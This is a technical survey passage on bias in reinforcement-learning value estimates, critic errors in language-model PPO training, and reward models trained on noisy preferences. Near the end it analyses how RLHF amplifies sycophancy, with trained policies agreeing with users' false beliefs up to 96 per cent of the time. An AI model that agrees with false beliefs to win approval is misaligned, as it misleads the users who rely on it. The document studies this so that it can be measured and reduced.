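where the spread of two critics is half the distance between them. If they estimate 10 and 14, the average is 12 and the spread is 2. The minimum corresponds to β = 1 and gives 10. Setting β to 0 gives 12, and a negative β makes the estimate optimistic, up to 14 at β = −1.

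Nauman and Cygan interpret a positive β as risk aversion, since a learner with an exponential utility function would also penalize uncertain values. The match is only approximate, because their derivation subtracts a multiple of the variance. Doubling the disagreement between critics would then quadruple the penalty, but it only doubles the penalty when the learner takes the minimum of the critics' estimates. The risk also comes from uncertainty about the values, which more data can reduce, rather than from randomness in the rewards.

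The best β depends on the task. *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan, 2024) compared pessimistic and optimistic learners over ten random seeds. The pessimistic learner did far better on Humanoid, a simulated human body, and the optimistic one did far better on Hopper. Choosing the right level of pessimism could help more than updating the networks many more times per step, which takes much more computation. The 2025 conference version starts from the same comparison. The Hopper result seems to conflict with TD3, where Hopper benefited from the minimum, but the two studies used different base algorithms and simulation suites, so the right amount of pessimism depends on more than the robot's body.

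Several methods adjust the level during training. Dorka and colleagues use recent returns as the guide. After at least 1,000 steps, at the end of an episode, they update

β := β + a × Σ[R(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_t, a_t)]

where R is the observed return and the sum covers about the last 5,000 steps. In their notation a larger β means more optimism, so overestimation lowers β. In their version of TD3, critic k learns from the target

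r + γ[β Q_k + (1 − β) min(Q₁, Q₂)]

At β = 0 this is the ordinary minimum, and at β = 1 each critic uses its own estimate. Returns are too noisy to be good targets for single states, but here they only adjust one slowly changing number, so most of the noise averages out.

The main experiments apply this method to an algorithm with five critics, each of which predicts a range of possible returns. The algorithm drops the highest predictions before forming the target, and β determines how many. The experiments on six robot tasks compared automatic adjustment with dropping a fixed 0, 2 or 5 predictions per critic. No fixed number worked well on all six. Dropping none was substantially worse on three tasks, and dropping five matched the automatic version on only two. The automatic version also had a lower average error than any fixed setting. On twelve tasks with a robot arm, its success rate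 after two million steps was already above the final rate of SAC.

However, a single β cannot correct errors that differ between states. If half the estimates are too high and half are too low, the errors may sum to nearly zero, in which case β does not change and the measured bias is also close to zero.

Cetin and Celiktutan avoid waiting for returns. Their method, generalized pessimism learning, subtracts β times the average distance between critics from the estimate used in the target. It estimates the remaining bias from quantities that the critic's update has already computed:

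bias ≈ r + γ × (penalised estimate at s′) − Q(s, a)

It then raises β when the average is positive and lowers β when the average is negative. The reasoning is that the action at s′ comes from the current policy, which favors overestimated actions, while the action a comes from stored experience, so its value estimate should be more accurate.

The method's weakness is that both estimates come from the same critic. Suppose β is 0, γ is 0.99, and the critic's estimates are all exactly 100 too high. The target is then 99 too high and Q(s, a) is 100 too high, so the formula gives a bias of −1 and the method would make β more optimistic. The critic's own update would meanwhile lower its estimates, but slowly. Cetin and Celiktutan acknowledge that bias can enter the critic this way, but report that the method worked from a range of starting values of β.

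In tests, the method reached a score of 5,000 on Humanoid in under 100,000 steps, more than nine times faster than SAC. Part of that gain comes from using more critics and more updates per step. The method was 2.5 times faster than REDQ, an earlier algorithm that also does both.

The method of Nauman and colleagues sets aside a small share of the experience, called a validation buffer, which neither the critics nor the policy train on. Apart from SAC's bonus for randomness, it chooses β to minimise the average over this buffer of

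[Q(s, a) − r − γ(average at s′ − β × spread at s′)]²

The critics have fitted their training data, so their errors on it look too small, and the held-out data give a fairer test. Squaring the error also gives more influence to transitions where the critics disagree about the next state, which are the ones β can change.

On 20 robot tasks with ten seeds each, the method scored 48 per cent higher than its baseline with two updates per step, and 27 per cent higher with sixteen. Holding back data slowed learning at first, but after a million steps the slowdown had disappeared unless half of the data was held back. Holding back about 3 per cent of the data was enough to get most of the benefit.

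Like generalized pessimism learning, the method assumes that the critics are right on average about stored actions. The 2025 version of *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* adds that this assumption may fail when the policy changes quickly or acts very randomly. Noisy transitions could also cause problems. The average squared error includes the target's variance as well as its bias, so the method might adjust β to reduce the variance instead of the bias. This matters little in nearly deterministic simulations such as these, but it could matter elsewhere.

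Hwang and Hong (2025) proposed a "moderate target" that doesn't need several critics. It is a weighted average of the ordinary estimate and a low expectile of the critic's estimates over the actions available in the state. Suppose the policy is equally likely to take an action with an estimate of 10 or one with an estimate of 14. The expectile at level 1/3 is 11.3, and with equal weights an ordinary estimate of 14 would become 12.7. The size of the correction depends on how much the estimates vary between actions, and some of that variation reflects real differences in value. The correction would therefore lower the target even if every estimate were correct, and it would barely change the target for a policy that nearly always takes the same action.

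### Does lower bias bring higher reward?

The validation-buffer experiments are some of the best evidence that more accurate value estimates lead to higher reward. Nauman and colleagues compared five ways of setting pessimism with identical networks and settings, and the method with the lowest error also earned the most reward. Dorka and colleagues likewise found lower error and higher scores on average over their six tasks. But changing β, which sets the pessimism in these algorithms, also changes what the policy is trained to maximise and therefore which actions it explores, so the higher reward may not come from the more accurate estimates.

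On CartPole, where the program balances a pole on a moving cart, Wagenbach and Sabatelli found a large bias that had little effect on performance. With γ = 0.999, the correct starting value is about 181. DQN's estimate was 1,459 too high, making it about nine times the correct value, while the double version's was 132 too low. With γ = 0.97, DQN's estimate was only 3.5 too high. All three balanced the pole about equally well, probably because DQN overestimated both actions by similar amounts, which doesn't change the choice between them.

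In the blackjack experiment, self-correcting Q-learning had the most accurate value estimates but won less than two more biased methods. Its estimates at the start of the game were only 0.001 too low, while those of Q-learning were 0.026 too high with a constant step size and 0.031 too high with smoothed rewards. The experiment measured bias only for starting hands, so it could have missed errors in later decisions about whether to draw another card.

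In a more systematic test, Omura and colleagues trained SAC's critic with an expectile above 0.5, which makes it more optimistic. They either kept the expectile fixed or lowered it steadily to 0.5 during training. The table gives average scores out of 1,000 on ten robot tasks.

| Starting level | Kept fixed | Lowered to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ordinary SAC) | 658 | – |
| 0.6 | 714 | – |
| 0.7 | 731 | 720 |
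| 0.8 | 683 | 742 |
| 0.9 | 588 | 746 |
| 0.95 | 365 | 736 |

The measured bias rose with the fixed level, while the score rose up to a level of 0.7 and then fell. SAC already uses the minimum of two critics, so a mild upward bias may have cancelled some of the minimum's downward bias. Lowering the level during training made its starting value matter much less. The bias then ended up close to that of ordinary SAC, but the score was almost 90 points higher, so the final bias was a poor measure of how well the policy had learned.

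The results for single tasks agree with those of Nauman and colleagues. On a hopping task, a fixed level of 0.7 beat ordinary SAC. On a humanoid running task, the same level helped early in training but then made learning unstable, and the score dropped sharply. A humanoid has many more joints than a hopper, which probably gives the policy more ways to find actions that the critic overrates.

Early optimism helps because it leads the policy to try new actions. Suppose the usual action is worth 0.4, which the critic estimates correctly, and an untried one is worth 0.6. If the critic estimates the untried action at 0.9, the policy tries it, and the new data correct the error. If the critic estimates it at 0.3, a policy that follows the critic never tries it, so the error remains. The measured bias is then zero, because the policy takes only the action whose estimate is correct. Fujimoto and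 colleagues preferred underestimation because the policy avoids underestimated actions and so doesn't spread the error, but by avoiding them it may never gather the data that would correct it.

This matters most when rewards are sparse, since a learner has to keep trying actions that have not yet led to a reward. Cetin and Celiktutan tested their method, learned pessimism, on twelve tasks in which a robot learns from camera images, many with sparse rewards. The baseline, which takes the minimum of two critics, averaged a score of 671 after three million frames. Learned pessimism raised this to 720. In a further version, the policy trained on deliberately optimistic estimates at first, while the critic's targets were still designed to be unbiased. That version averaged 744, and the extra gain came mainly on the tasks where the learner had been exploring too little.

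## Measured errors of critics in language-model training

Researchers can check a language model's critic more precisely than a robot's, because they can have the model continue an unfinished response hundreds of times from exactly the same text. When a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the Monte Carlo reference value is the share of continuations that end in a right answer.

### How precise the reference values are

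Li and colleagues checked critics at 19 evenly spaced points in each of 64 responses. At each point, they sampled 128 continuations, then added 64 at a time until the 95 per cent confidence interval extended no more than 0.04 either side of the estimate or they reached 256 continuations. Sampling stops at 128 only if the success rate is below about 5 per cent or above 95 per cent. If the rate is between 12 and 88 per cent, 256 continuations are too few to reach the target precision, and at 50 per cent the interval extends about 0.06 either side. The whole check takes between 156,000 and 311,000 continuations.

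Changes in value are harder to measure than values. If two points each have a success rate near 0.5 and 128 continuations, the difference between their reference values has a standard error of 0.0625. When the true change is also 0.0625, the measured change has the wrong sign about one time in six, so even a perfect critic would seem to get the direction wrong that often. Noise in the reference values therefore moves any measured accuracy towards 50 per cent. To address this, Wang and colleagues also report results for only those changes that exceed one standard error.

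The Brier score, a common score for comparing predictions with outcomes, is the average of (prediction − outcome)². Even a perfect critic scores above zero because the outcome is still uncertain. At a point with a 0.7 chance of success, predicting 0.7 gives an average score of 0.21, and predicting 0.9 gives 0.25.

The expected calibration error is the average gap between the mean prediction and the observed success rate in each bin of predictions, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. If one bin has 60 predictions averaging 0.8 and a success rate of 60 per cent, and another has 40 predictions averaging 0.3 and a success rate of 35 per cent, the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. The maximum calibration error is the largest single gap, which is 0.2 in this example.

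A critic can have no calibration error and still be useless. If half of the points have a success rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1, a critic that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since half of all attempts succeed. The problem does show up in its Brier score, which is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for a critic that predicts the true success rates.

### A critic that starts as a reward model

Engineers often start the critic from a trained reward model, since both read text and output a number. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that this can ruin training on problems that require a long chain of thought, the written reasoning before an answer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. Soon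 after PPO training began, its responses became much shorter and its scores fell.

The checker scored only the final answer, so its reward did not favour short responses, but the critic's estimates did. A reward model is trained to score the last token of a complete response, and this one gave lower scores to earlier tokens, where the text was less complete. The estimates therefore rose along the response, and each rise added a positive prediction error to the advantages of the tokens before it. Yuan and colleagues found that advantages were more inflated for earlier tokens, and they attribute the shortening to this.

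That explanation needs one more step, because such a bonus cancels in the policy update unless one of the possible next tokens ends the response. The experiments used rewards of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose stopping now and continuing would both earn 0 on average, but the critic values all unfinished text at −0.5. With one-step targets, stopping is scored at its real average of 0 and continuing at the critic's estimate of −0.5, so the policy learns to stop. The experiments used λ = 0.95, which gives almost the same result when the end of the response is hundreds of tokens away.

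The critic's targets also used λ = 0.95. The actual reward therefore has almost no weight in targets far from the end of a response, where the critic learns mostly from its own later estimates. Yuan and colleagues call this reward signal decay. The decay would do no harm if the later estimates were right, so it is better described as a reason the initial bias lasts than as a separate bias.

As a remedy, they first hold the policy fixed and train the critic on full returns (λ = 1) from its responses until the critic's loss is low. During policy training, they keep λ at 1 for the critic's targets and use a lower λ for the policy's advantages. With the pretrained critic, response length no longer collapsed. With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, the AIME score was 41.9 per cent, compared with 5.6 for ordinary PPO and 35.8 for GRPO.

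After 100 steps of policy training, the AIME score was 20.6 per cent with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1 per cent with 100 and 25.1 per cent with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that 150 steps of pretraining made the critic overfit.

The case for separate λ settings is less clear. A version without them scored 29.4 per cent, but its scores on AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, match those of a run that used λ = 1 for both the critic and the policy. The comparison therefore probably shows the harm from noisier policy updates rather than from reward signal decay in the critic. It also conflicts with *Start Classifying*, where λ = 1 worked best for the policy. This may be because responses in that study were less than half as long, and full returns become noisier as responses get longer.

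*VAPO* (2025), from the same company, ByteDance, keeps both parts of the remedy and makes the policy's λ depend on the length l of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

The engineer chooses the constant α. For long responses, the final reward's weight in the first token's advantage is about e^(−1/α), whatever the length. This weight is 0.37 with α = 1 and two in a billion with α = 0.05. The formula treats short and long responses more equally, but unless α is fairly large, the early tokens' advantages still depend almost entirely on the critic.

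This method raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 5 per cent with ordinary PPO to 60 per cent. It also changes how PPO clips its updates, adds an extra loss on correct answers and samples several responses per problem, so better value estimates can explain only part of the gain.

### Predictions that stay flat

A critic trained on full returns from the start can still fail to track changes in value within a response. Li and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, using λ = 1 throughout and training only the critic for the first 20 batches. The reference values often changed sharply from one measured point to the next, but the critic's predictions barely moved and sometimes moved in the wrong direction, a pattern Li and colleagues call value flattening.

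The example responses have large jumps, but a plot of changes between adjacent points shows the same pattern. During training, the critic became better at telling successful responses from failed ones, while a smaller share of the variation in its predictions occurred within responses. The critic may have learned mainly which problems the policy could solve, rather than which steps helped.

Li and colleagues found a similar effect in FrozenLake, a small game in which a player crosses a slippery grid with holes in it. Reaching the goal earns 1 and falling into a hole earns 0, so the value of a square is the chance of reaching the goal from there. When they enlarged the grid and kept the training settings fixed, the critic's predictions became less accurate and differed less between neighbouring squares.

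They conclude that flattening gets worse as the number of states grows. However, the goal is also harder to reach on a larger grid, and with fixed settings the critic probably gets less data about each square. Increasing the training data in proportion to the grid's size would help separate these causes.

### Does the loss favour flat predictions?

Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the critic's loss. Every token in a response has the same target, the final outcome R. If v_t is the prediction at token t and v̄ is the average prediction over all T tokens, the loss for the response splits into two parts:

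(1/T) Σ(v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ(v_t − v̄)²

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the response. The paper calls it an implicit variance penalty because, for any given average, the loss is lowest when all the predictions in the response are equal.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't follow that the loss favours a flat critic overall. In a response with two measured points, for example, the chance of success might be 0.5 at the first point. The next step is equally likely to be good, which raises the chance to 0.9, or bad, which lowers it to 0.1. The table gives the average loss over many such responses.

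| Predictions | Error of the average prediction | Variance within the response | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true values | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Predicting the true values incurs the variance penalty but reduces the other term by much more. In a response with a good step, predicting 0.7 at both points would do better than predicting 0.5 and then 0.9. But no critic can predict 0.7 before good steps and 0.3 before bad ones, because the text at the first point is the same in both cases.

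The same is true in general. At a state with true value V, the expected squared loss of a prediction v is

(v − V)² + V(1 − V)

The second term doesn't depend on the prediction, so the loss is lowest at v = V. Wang and colleagues prove this by setting the derivative to zero. With unlimited data and a network that could fit every state, the variance penalty would therefore cause no flattening.

The failure must come from fitting. A long response is practically unique after its first few words, and the critic sees only one outcome for it. A network that memorised its training data would predict that outcome at every token, so its predictions would be perfectly flat across the response. Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring tokens have very similar internal representations in the critic, and that training on them changes its parameters in similar directions. The thousands of updates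 from one response therefore contain much less information than thousands of independent updates would, and they tend to move all the predictions for that response together.

Their correction trains the critic at only three points in each response, 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the way through, and adds a fourth at 95 per cent for responses of at least 6,144 tokens. Everything else in PPO stays the same. The mean squared error against the reference values fell by 36, 11 and 21 per cent at the three main points. The new critic was trained at these points, so the figures may overstate the improvement elsewhere. However, it also followed the reference values more closely along whole responses for the six problems Li and colleagues plotted.

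The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6 to 45.6 per cent for the four-billion-parameter model and from 48.5 to 50.5 per cent for an eight-billion-parameter model.

Neither of their explanations fully accounts for these results. With three points, the loss splits as before and the variance term has the same relative weight. Overlap between neighbouring tokens is a better explanation, because scores stayed high with up to eight points per response and dropped with 16 or 64. But three randomly placed points scored 36.6 per cent, slightly below ordinary PPO. If the placement is uniform, the closest two of three random points are on average an eighth of the response apart, or 1,000 tokens in a response of 8,000, so they should overlap very little.

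Coverage of the end of the response may matter more. Without the fourth point, at 95 per cent, the rate of repetitive responses rose from 1.1 to 18.3 per cent, although the score fell by only 1.5 points.

### The direction of change

Wang and colleagues tested whether the critic correctly predicts if the value rises or falls. In one response, the model wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution. The reference value fell by 0.992, from near certainty to almost no chance, while the critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

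A systematic test measured nine points in each of 512 responses at five stages of PPO training, using an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. The critic predicted the right direction 50.34 per cent of the time at the first stage and 45.91 per cent at the last, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

The two figures cover different sets of changes because the policy improved between the first and last stages. The reference value changed between neighbouring points in 68 per cent of cases at the first stage and 49 per cent at the last. The critic's lower figure at the last stage could therefore come partly from the remaining cases being harder, though the critic was already performing at about chance level at the first stage.

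Their own critic uses the log-odds of success, log(V/(1 − V)). By Bayes' rule, a token changes the log-odds by

log [P(token | success) / P(token | failure)]

where both probabilities refer to the current point in the response. If a token is three times as common in responses that go on to succeed, it multiplies the odds by three, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.75. Instead of predicting each value separately, the critic outputs one such change per token, adds up all the changes so far, and converts the sum to a probability. It trains on the final outcome with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

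The Bayes formula does not guarantee that the critic learns the right changes in log-odds, because adding up such changes can produce any sequence of values between 0 and 1. The structure does alter the training signal, because each change affects every later value and is trained on the errors at all of them. As a result, no two tokens receive exactly the same signal.

Wang and colleagues held the policy fixed when they compared the two designs, so both critics estimated the same true values. The table gives the percentage of changes whose direction each critic predicted correctly, with 95 per cent intervals.

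| Critic | All nonzero changes | Changes above one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, squared loss | 50.5 (49.2–51.8) | 51.2 (49.6–52.7) |
| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 50.7 (49.3–52.1) | 51.1 (49.5–52.7) |
| Cumulative, cross-entropy | 52.7 (51.7–53.8) | 53.9 (52.6–55.3) |

The new critic is only three or four percentage points better than guessing. Its intervals overlap slightly with those of the ordinary critic, so the evidence for a real difference between them is fairly weak. Even with a fixed policy, the ordinary critics did no better than guessing, so a moving policy can't be the only cause of the problem.

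When each critic trained together with its own policy, the new critic's lead grew to between 4 and 7 points after the first stage. Wang and colleagues also report a much larger gain in how often the sign of the critic's advantage matched that of the reference advantage. This gain is probably an artefact. The reference advantage is R minus the reference value, and their critic's advantage is R minus a prediction strictly between 0 and 1. Both are positive after a success and negative after a failure, however poor the prediction is, unless every continuation has the same outcome as the original response. The signs then differ because the reference advantage is exactly zero.

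The measure should therefore favour the policy with fewer points where success or failure is certain. Most cases where neighbouring reference values are identical occur at such points. The next table compares the reported gain with the difference in how often the reference value changed, both in percentage points.

| Training step | Gain in sign agreement | Difference in nonzero changes |
|---|---|---|
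| 100 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 15.3 | 13.8 |
| 300 | 16.6 | 14.8 |
| 400 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| 500 | 19.4 | 18.9 |

The two columns are almost the same, so the gain in sign agreement reflects the policies more than the critics. The value estimates are better evidence about the critics. On AIME responses, the new critic had a lower average error than the ordinary one at every position, although its error grew towards the end of the response. The policy also improved, and the eight-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.5 per cent with ordinary PPO to 45.9 per cent.

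### Balanced advantages and calibration

*Start Classifying* changes the critic's loss instead of its structure. Its method, HL-Gauss, divides the range from −0.1 to 1.1 into 101 bins, and the critic predicts a probability for each bin. The target is a bell curve around the observed return, spread over two or three bins. The critic trains with cross-entropy, and PPO uses the mean of the predicted distribution as the value.

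This does not change what an ideal critic would predict. If a state succeeds with probability p, the ideal distribution has weight p around 1 and the rest around 0, so its mean is p. Any improvement over the squared loss must again come from a better fit.

*Start Classifying* measured the advantages after 300 steps of training a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, using only the AIME 2024 problems that the policy solved sometimes but not always. Because the advantage is R minus the prediction, the average predictions can be calculated from these measurements.

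| Critic | Average advantage, failures | Average advantage, successes | Average prediction, failures | Average prediction, successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | −0.597 | +0.227 | 0.597 | 0.773 |
| HL-Gauss | −0.466 | +0.458 | 0.466 | 0.542 |

With the squared loss, the average penalty for a failure is 2.63 times the average reward for a success. With HL-Gauss the ratio is 1.02, which the paper treats as a sign of better calibration.

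Balance alone doesn't show this. If a share p of the responses succeeds and the critic is right on average, the positive and negative advantages must cancel:

p × (average advantage of successes) = (1 − p) × (average penalty for failures)

The ratio of the penalty to the reward is therefore p/(1 − p). For a perfect critic, this ratio is 1 only if half the responses succeed, and it is 9 if 90 per cent succeed. A critic that predicts 0.5 for every response has a ratio of 1 however often the policy succeeds.

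A ratio of 2.63 would be correct for a success rate of 72 per cent, and 1.02 for about 50 per cent. The benchmark scores allow a rough check of these rates. The model trained with the squared loss solved AIME 2024 problems in 34.3 per cent of attempts, and it solved 63.3 per cent of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. Its success rate on the problems it solved at least once was therefore about 54 per cent, below the 72 per cent that its ratio implies, which suggests that its critic was too optimistic. The same calculation for HL-Gauss gives 46 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that its ratio implies. The check is approximate because the advantage measurements used 64 attempts per problem and left out problems that the policy always solved.

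The ratio does not measure how much higher a critic's average prediction is for successes than for failures. That gap was 0.176 with squared loss but only 0.076 with HL-Gauss. If the two sets of responses were similar, the better-balanced HL-Gauss critic separated good attempts from bad ones less clearly.

Direct calibration tests provide stronger evidence for HL-Gauss. *Start Classifying* took 7,680 unfinished AIME 2024 responses and estimated a reference value for each from 256 continuations. HL-Gauss lowered the Brier score by 19.4 per cent and the expected calibration error by 18.4 per cent. The maximum calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30, so the critic was still far off in its worst bin.

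The squared-loss critic overestimated states that were likely to fail and underestimated those that were likely to succeed. Predictions that stay too close to the average would produce this pattern. Even the best possible predictions from the text would show some of it if the text did not fully reveal the chance of success. The HL-Gauss critic had almost no bias in any range, which is hard to explain by the removal of a single constant offset.

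Classification alone does not explain the improvement. With a critic that had only two bins, for success and failure, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 15.5 per cent, compared with 15.9 per cent for squared loss and 18.7 per cent for HL-Gauss. Wang and colleagues also found that changing an ordinary critic from squared loss to cross-entropy hardly affected its accuracy on the direction of change. Making the bell curve a third wider reduced the HL-Gauss average to 17.0 per cent.

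### Larger critics, critics that reason, and ensembles

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger critics have lower error, as they might if the problem is fitting. They kept an eight-billion-parameter policy fixed and trained ordinary critics with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters on full returns. They tuned the learning rate and amount of data for each size and repeated every setup with ten random seeds. The average error was about the same at all sizes, but the error varied sharply between seeds.

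Some researchers argue that the design itself limits these critics. An ordinary critic processes the text once, through a fixed number of layers, and immediately outputs a number. Theorists have constructed decision problems whose values probably require more sequential computations than any fixed number of layers can perform. A larger network of the same kind would not overcome this limit. But their theorem doesn't show that estimating the chance of solving an ordinary mathematics problem is as hard. The variation between seeds suggests that optimisation also contributes to the errors, because a limit on what a network can represent would be the same for every seed.

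Shan and colleagues instead use a generative critic, a language model that reasons in writing before it gives a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt contains the problem, the partial solution, the size of the policy model and the policy's recent average success rate. The critic first learns the format from examples written by GPT-5, then trains by reinforcement learning on actual returns. It needs the second stage because GPT-5 itself estimated values poorly when it had little information about the policy. The value of a partial solution depends on how well the policy can finish it, as well as on whether it is correct so far.

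The generative critics improved more with size and varied less between seeds. They also produced better policies in long training runs, although PPO with an ordinary critic already learned from fewer samples than methods without a critic. Their main drawback is the computation needed to write an explanation for every segment of a response that they score. Their scale is also coarse. Success rates of 2 and 4 per cent both round to 0, so on hard problems a step can double the chance of success without changing the score.

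Training several small critics and averaging their predictions would be a cheaper response to the variation between seeds. Since small critics were about as accurate as large ones, eight with 0.6 billion parameters each could replace one with eight billion and still use fewer parameters. If all k critics share an error b, and each also has an independent error with standard deviation s, the mean squared error of their average is

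b² + s²/k

With b = 0.2 and s = 0.1, one critic has a mean squared error of 0.05, and the average of four has 0.0425. Adding more critics cannot bring the error below 0.04. Averaging therefore reduces errors that depend on the seed, but not flattening if all the critics are flat. Disagreement between the critics would not reveal the flattening either, because critics that all miss the same jump agree with each other.

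### How far the measurements extend

The reference values in these studies come from Qwen policies with four to eight billion parameters solving mathematics problems. ByteDance used a larger model in its experiments but diagnosed the critic from its average predictions and advantages by position. Critics for larger policies may make different errors, although the results of Shan and colleagues give little reason to expect a larger critic alone to help.

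Policy scores have been measured on a slightly wider range of tasks than critic errors. With the cumulative critic, a three-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 16.3 to 19.9 per cent on mathematics, and a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by an average of 7 points on five programming benchmarks. HL-Gauss raised the average on seven question-answering tasks that use a search engine from 44.9 to 47.1 per cent. These results suggest that the corrections are useful outside mathematics, but they don't show whether critics make the same errors there.

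The studies are also not fully independent. The papers by Li and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues share several authors and a laboratory, and the two ByteDance papers build on each other. The finding that ordinary critics poorly track changes within a response has the best support, because Shan and colleagues found large errors in a separate experiment with a fixed policy.

The ranking of the corrections is much less certain. Ordinary critics varied sharply between random seeds, but the confidence intervals of Wang and colleagues account only for the sampling of responses, not for variation between training runs. A difference of two or three points between two trained critics could therefore be partly due to their seeds.

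Critic errors are also easier to measure in mathematics with an automatic checker, because every continuation ends in a clear success or failure and the checker can score millions of them with little compute.

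## Reward models trained on noisy human preferences

Judges who compare responses to train a reward model sometimes pick the worse one because they are tired, lack expertise, or favor it for reasons other than quality. Random mistakes mostly shrink the differences between the model's scores, while mistakes that many judges share can lead the model to score worse responses higher.

### What random flips do to the scores

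Suppose careful judges would choose response A over response B with probability p, and random mistakes then reverse each recorded label with probability f. The data show A as the winner with probability

q = (1 − f)p + f(1 − p) = (1 − 2f)p + f

If p is 0.9 and f is 0.2, q is 0.74. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to enough of these labels learns the score gap log(q/(1 − q)), which is 1.05. Without the flips it would have learned 2.20. The order survives because

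q − 1/2 = (1 − 2f)(p − 1/2)

so q and p are on the same side of one half whenever f is below one half.

Larger gaps shrink proportionally more. At the same flip rate, a true gap of 0.41 becomes 0.24 and one of 4.60 becomes 1.35. No gap can exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, however obvious the better response is, so multiplying all the scores by a constant can't restore the true gaps.

Uneven shrinkage can also reverse the order of two responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose responses A, B, C and D have true scores of 5, 4.39, 0 and 2.20. Judges compare A only with C, B only with D, and D also with C. After the flips, the gap between A and C is 1.36, while the gaps between B and D and between D and C are about 1.05 each. With C at 0, the model therefore scores B at 2.09 and A at 1.36, although A is better.

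Accuracy on pairs like those in the training data can be very robust to label noise. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Im and Li assume that the examples form two clusters with opposite preferred answers. If the clusters are well separated, the error rate stays near zero until the flip rate comes within a small margin of one half. With N examples, that margin shrinks in proportion to √(log N / N). When the clusters overlap more, the same accuracy requires many more examples.

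### Preferences that raters share

Unlike random label flips, a preference that raters share can reverse which response in a pair is more likely to be chosen. Suppose a user states a false belief, and one response corrects it while another agrees with it. If raters choose the agreeing response 60 per cent of the time, the reward model learns to score it 0.41 higher than the correction. Collecting more labels from the same raters makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

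Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse what happens when a policy trains on such scores in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. The training objective usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. The best policy under this objective multiplies the base model's probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

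Suppose the base model agrees with the false belief 30 per cent of the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.41 more than every correction. The trained policy then agrees 39 per cent of the time with β = 1, 76 per cent with β = 0.2, and 96 per cent with β = 0.1. A mild preference among raters can therefore lead the policy to agree almost every time. If the base model never agrees with the belief, however, the trained policy won't either.

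Average scores don't always predict whether sycophancy will rise or fall. Shapira and colleagues prove that sycophancy on a prompt rises exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher for agreeing responses than for corrections. Suppose all corrections score 0, while nine in ten agreeing responses score −1 and the tenth scores 3, so agreeing responses score 0.6 lower on average. If 30 per cent of responses agree at first, that share falls to 29 per cent with β = 10 but rises to 50 per cent with β = 1, because the rare high scores then dominate the average of e^(r/β).

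The same thing happens in best-of-n selection, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. In this example, the selected response agrees with the false belief 12 per cent of the time for n = 4, 39 per cent for n = 16 and 86 per cent for n = 64. A test with a small n would suggest that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often gave higher scores to agreeing responses in their experiments. They propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of agreeing responses, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above the base model's level. The penalty requires a reliable way to recognise such agreement, and it leaves the base model's sycophancy in place.

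### Experiments with damaged labels

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 8,700 comparisons from HelpSteer2, in which annotators rated how much better one response was than the other on a seven-level scale from −3 to 3. To add noise, the researchers replaced some of these ratings with random draws from the scale. The reward models, built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, learned the score thresholds between the levels as well as the scores. The team tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which measure how often a model scores the better of two responses higher.

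A randomly drawn label reverses the direction of a preference only three times in seven, and one time in seven it produces a tie. The second column of the table shows the flip rate equivalent to each share of replaced labels, based on these odds and leaving out ties.

| Labels replaced | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench average | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.843 | 0.654 |
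| 25% | 0.11 | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.23 | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.36 | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.532 | 0.452 |

With half of the training labels random, the model still ranked about three quarters of the RewardBench pairs correctly. With unlimited data, the random labels would not have changed which response ranked higher in directly compared pairs, so the decline in accuracy probably reflects the limited number of examples.

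In a second test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by one level. RewardBench accuracy was 0.808 with 75 per cent of labels moved and 0.846 with all moved. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it, which explains why accuracy held up. The difference between the two results suggests that separate training runs can vary by several points, so the first small drops in the table are uncertain.

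*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a much larger dataset of 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of human judges. Reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters then learned from these labels. In the noisy version, the Bradley-Terry formula converted the large model's scores into label probabilities, and 33.6 per cent of the labels favoured the lower-scoring response.

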